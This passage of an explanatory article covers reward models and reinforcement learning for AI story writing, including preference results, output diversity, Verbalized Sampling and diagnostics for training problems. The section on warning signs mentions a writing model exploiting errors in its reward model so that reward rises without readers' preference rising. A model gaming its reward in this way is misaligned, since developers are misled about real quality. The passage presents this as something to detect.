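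The method also had the best scores for speaking in character. But the 3-billion-parameter model's score for sensible content fell from 3.11 before training to 2.60 after it. Language models gave all these scores, and Cao and colleagues did not ask human readers which responses they preferred.

### Story training and human preference

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, did ask people to judge the results. In January 2026 they introduced a reward model that compares two stories and explains its choice. It agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 pairs, compared with 54.1% for a standard Bradley-Terry model of the same size. They then used it to train a 72-billion-parameter story model with GRPO. People compared the stories on 300 new prompts:

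| Opponent | Trained model preferred | Tie | Opponent preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Model trained with a standard reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

These are clear gains in preference, but the study did not measure how much the trained model's stories differed from each other, and the reward gives some reason for concern about this. During training, the method picks one story from each group at random and gives every other story +1 if the reward model prefers it to that story and −1 otherwise. A near-tie therefore gets the same reward as a clear win, even without division by the standard deviation. If the reward model always preferred the ornate ferry opening to the plain one, the ornate opening would get +1 when compared with the plain one, and the plain opening would get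 −1 when compared with the ornate one, although readers split 56–44.

*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for both long stories and short texts such as greetings. Each output gets +2 or −2 from a single comparison with another output in its group, with no ties. The method also penalises unsuitable lengths, planning a short text, and failing to plan a long one. It then divides by the standard deviation. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on a broad writing benchmark rose from 77.1 to 82.4, and its share of greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. Both results come from automated evaluation, without a human study, and neither measures variety across outputs.

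Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a reward model on 1,282 paragraphs that language models had written and professional writers had revised. The reward model learned to score each revised version above the original. Training on edits makes close comparisons more informative, because the two texts share most of their content and differ where an expert saw a fault. In a test that applied the edits one at a time, each edit raised the median score by about 0.2.

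They then had a language model produce 20 edited versions of a draft and used the reward model to choose the best. The nine writers ranked the chosen version, a random edit and the original draft from 1 (best) to 3. On average, they preferred the reward model's choices, which had a mean rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edits and 2.26 for the originals. Again, the study did not measure variety. Edits can pass on the editors' shared habits as well as their skill. If the editors usually cut ornate phrases, for instance, a model trained on the reward might write plain prose even for a gothic novel.

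### Verbalized Sampling

Users can recover some variety after training by changing the prompt. With Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, users request several responses with a probability for each, such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They can also request unlikely responses, such as those with probabilities below 0.10.

The idea is that a narrowed model gives the most typical answer to any request. A request for one joke would therefore keep producing the same joke, while a request for a set of jokes with probabilities would produce a varied set, closer to what the model learned before preference training.

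Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of asking for responses. They collected 30 responses to each of 100 prompts per task, asking for five at a time where the method allowed it. The diversity scores are percentages based on embeddings, averaged over several models. In a separate study, people rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One response | Five responses | Five with probabilities |
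|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, diversity score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, diversity score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized Sampling scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high for variety as asking for one response. For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for five at once. For stories, people noticed almost no extra variety until the prompt also asked for the probability of each story.

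In another test, the researchers followed a 70-billion-parameter model through training. After DPO, its poems had 23.8% of the base model's diversity with an ordinary prompt and 66.8% with Verbalized Sampling, so the trained model could still produce much of the variety.

The method works less well with smaller models. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity, and the basic prompt reduced quality more in smaller ones. Prompts that asked the model to reason first or to answer over several turns mostly avoided this loss. Quality also drops when the prompt asks for too many responses at once, which is a particular problem for long stories.

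The model also generates the probabilities as text, so they don't measure how often it would write each response. Because the method doesn't change the model, five stories with different plots can still share the same sentence rhythms and recurring images.

### Signs of trouble during training

Repeated openings and phrases are the easiest sign to check. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", all three published responses to the ordinary prompt began with a woman named Elara vanishing and leaving one side of the bed cold. At regular points in training, developers can sample 50 stories for each prompt in a fixed set and count the most common first sentences, names and phrases. They should compare these counts with the starting model's and, if possible, with counts from human stories. A phrase that spreads across unrelated prompts is especially suspicious,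 because it can't be a response to what the prompts asked for.

Another warning sign is a rising reward without a matching rise in readers' preference. If a calibrated reward increases by 1 on every prompt, readers should prefer the newer stories about 73% of the time. With 200 blind comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, which is too large to detect a slight improvement but small enough to distinguish 73% from an even split. If readers split evenly, the writing model is probably exploiting errors in the reward model.

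Rewards that compare outputs within the same group can't show this kind of progress. When *UniCreative* compares two outputs, either is equally likely to be the one being scored. If the judge treats both positions alike, the +2 and −2 rewards should average zero, and the other parts of the reward can only lower that average. But the average reward for the larger models rose to about 0.3. Unless the researchers rescaled the plotted reward, the judge must have chosen the output being scored at least 57.5% of the time, which suggests a bias towards its position. To measure progress, developers who use such rewards need to compare new outputs with those from a fixed earlier version of the model.

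Developers should also watch for shrinking differences between samples by tracking the number of clusters, the average similarity of outputs and the spread of rewards before any division. Some narrowing is normal early in training, as the model stops producing broken or irrelevant text. In *UniCreative*, the model's word choices became steadily more predictable as the reward rose, which Wei and colleagues interpret as the model settling on text that meets the criteria. It could also be a loss of variety, and only comparing many outputs for the same prompt would show whether it was.

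If variety keeps falling while readers' preference stays flat, further training is making the stories more alike without making them better. Developers can then return to an earlier checkpoint and resume with a larger β or without the division by standard deviation.
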